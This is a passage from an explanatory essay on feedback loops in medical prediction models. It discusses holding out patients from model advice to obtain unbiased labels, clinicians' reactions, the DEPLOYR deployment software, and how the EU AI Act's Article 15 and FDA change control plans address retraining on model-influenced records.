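A doctor may reasonably object to withholding advice that would have helped a patient. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that it can be unethical not to hold anyone out. If the hospital keeps an outdated score or retrains on distorted records, every patient gets a less accurate score, whereas holding out a small group limits the loss to those patients. This is a good argument for the population as a whole, but the held-out patients still bear a risk so that later patients get a better model.

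How much weight the argument deserves depends on the stakes. In the sepsis example, early treatment prevented 40 of 100 cases, so holding out 1,000 patients would mean 40 more cases of sepsis, which few hospitals would accept. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues concede that if it is unacceptable for even one person to go without a score, the hospital must use a less accurate one. They consider a held-out group easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay, where existing practice often works well and a missed case is rarely dangerous.

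When a label records a judgement, a hospital can avoid most of this conflict by recording the judgement first in a random sample of cases, then showing the prediction before anyone acts. This doesn't work when the label records an outcome, but the advice may be less useful than people assume. The two randomised trials of acute kidney injury alerts described earlier found no benefit for patients. The hospital won't know whether withholding advice harms patients until someone compares patients with and without it, which a held-out group makes possible.

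Doctors might also refuse to work with a system that behaves randomly. In 2020, Adam and colleagues wrote that randomisation "would not be accepted in the clinic" even if it could reduce the feedback loop, because two similar patients might get inconsistent predictions and doctors would stop trusting the model. They cited no survey or trial, and they were responding to a proposal to add randomness to the decisions themselves. Withholding some predictions doesn't give similar patients conflicting ones, and doctors are used to tests that aren't available for every patient. In 2022, Adam and colleagues proposed recording opinions for a random fraction of patients, which suggests that they don't object to random selection as such. Still, I know of no study that measured how clinicians react to withheld predictions, so the objection remains open.

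The technical work seems manageable. *DEPLOYR* (Corbin, Maclay and colleagues, 2023) describes software that connects researchers' models to Stanford's live medical records system. It can randomise which predictions doctors see, and it stores each prediction with its time and the data behind it. The team used it for a silent trial of twelve models over five weeks in early 2023, but did not test randomised display on doctors. The models' AUC was generally several points lower than on past records. For example, it fell from 0.79 to 0.71 for the model that predicted abnormal sodium results. The software reads data from one vendor's records system, so other hospitals would have to adapt it. The experts' time is probably a larger burden than the technical work.

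The hardest problem is that experts who use a model every day may have learned to judge the way it does, as described earlier, so that even their decisions on held-out cases lean towards its answers. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest treating a lasting change in experts' behaviour as one more change in the world since the last update. That is reasonable for a score that predicts patients' outcomes under current practice, but it doesn't work for a diagnosis, because what doctors learn from the model doesn't change the patient's condition.

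They also suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients. This separates the groups better but gives less information per case, because one doctor's cases tend to resemble each other. Suppose ten doctors decide 100 held-out cases each, and 5% of the variation in the results comes from differences between doctors. The 1,000 cases then give only about as much information as 170 independent ones. For a test, it may be cheaper to have a few experts from a hospital that doesn't use the model re-read a random sample. A hospital can also mix in cases where the answer is known and the model gets it wrong, then check whether its own doctors make the same mistakes more often than outside experts do.

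### What EU and US rules require

Article 15(4) of the European Union's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, covers feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they enter the market or go into service. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations, and address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

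The article doesn't mention or require unadvised cases, so a developer could argue that filtering suspect labels is enough mitigation. But without some labels that the model hadn't influenced, it would be hard to show that a measure had reduced the loop. The wording may also leave a gap. A system that updates itself every night clearly continues to learn, but it is less clear whether the article covers a model that stays fixed until its developer retrains it on a year of advised decisions and releases a new version.

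The duty does not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, it takes effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for those under Annex I, which covers regulated products such as medical devices. These dates reflect changes that the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) made to the act in July.

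In the United States, makers of AI medical devices can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make to the AI model, how it will carry out and test them, and their risks. If the FDA authorises the device with this plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance on these plans, finalised in December 2024, consists of nonbinding recommendations, so it doesn't require makers to collect cases decided without the AI's advice. A maker that intends to retrain on hospital records could commit to collecting such cases in the part of the plan that covers data collection and testing.

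Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned in 2023 that the approach to updates that the FDA outlined in 2019 could let biases caused by updating go undetected. A plan that a regulator reviews in advance reduces this risk only if its tests use labels that the old model didn't influence. If the maker tests each new version against advised decisions, the model can meet every target in the plan while getting worse.
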